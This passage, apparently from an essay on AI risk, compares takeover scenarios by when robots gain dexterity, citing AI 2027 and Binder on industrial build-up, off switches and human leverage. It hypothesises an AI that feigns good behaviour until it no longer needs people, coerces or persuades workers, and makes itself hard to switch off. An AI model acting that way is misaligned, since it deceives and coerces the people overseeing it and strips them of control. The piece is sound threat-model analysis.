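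| Middle: within a few years of that point | AI cooperates while people and robots build its workforce | The length of the build-up, perhaps one to several years |
| Late: a decade or more afterwards | AI needs human workers, so it is more likely to persuade or coerce people than to kill everyone | Possibly decades, if people keep control of what AI needs |

If robots became dexterous before AI became much more capable, AI's dependence on human labour would offer the least protection. Governments and companies would have to secure the robots in advance, for example by limiting who can update their software and by giving each one a physical off switch. They would at least have had time to learn from accidents with weaker AI. AI has proved major theorems but can't reliably finish a load of laundry, so this order currently looks the least likely.

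In the middle case, the build-up would serve as a warning, because factories, mines and orders for millions of reducers are hard to hide, and regulators could count robots much as they count aircraft. But people might not treat it as a threat. In AI 2027, the robots bring enormous wealth, and the AI behaves well until it no longer needs anyone. Binder thinks stopping an industrial explosion would be very hard, because any country that allowed it would become much richer and stronger than those that didn't. The best time to set limits would be before the first large factories opened, when a year's delay would still mean giving up little.

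If robotic dexterity arrives late, people will have the most time and the most leverage, because they could refuse to repair data centres or deliver parts. But they would have to recognize the danger and act together, and the AI could spend those years making itself useful to the people whose help it needed. A government that relied on AI to run its army and economy might be unwilling to switch it off, even if human technicians still did all the repairs.
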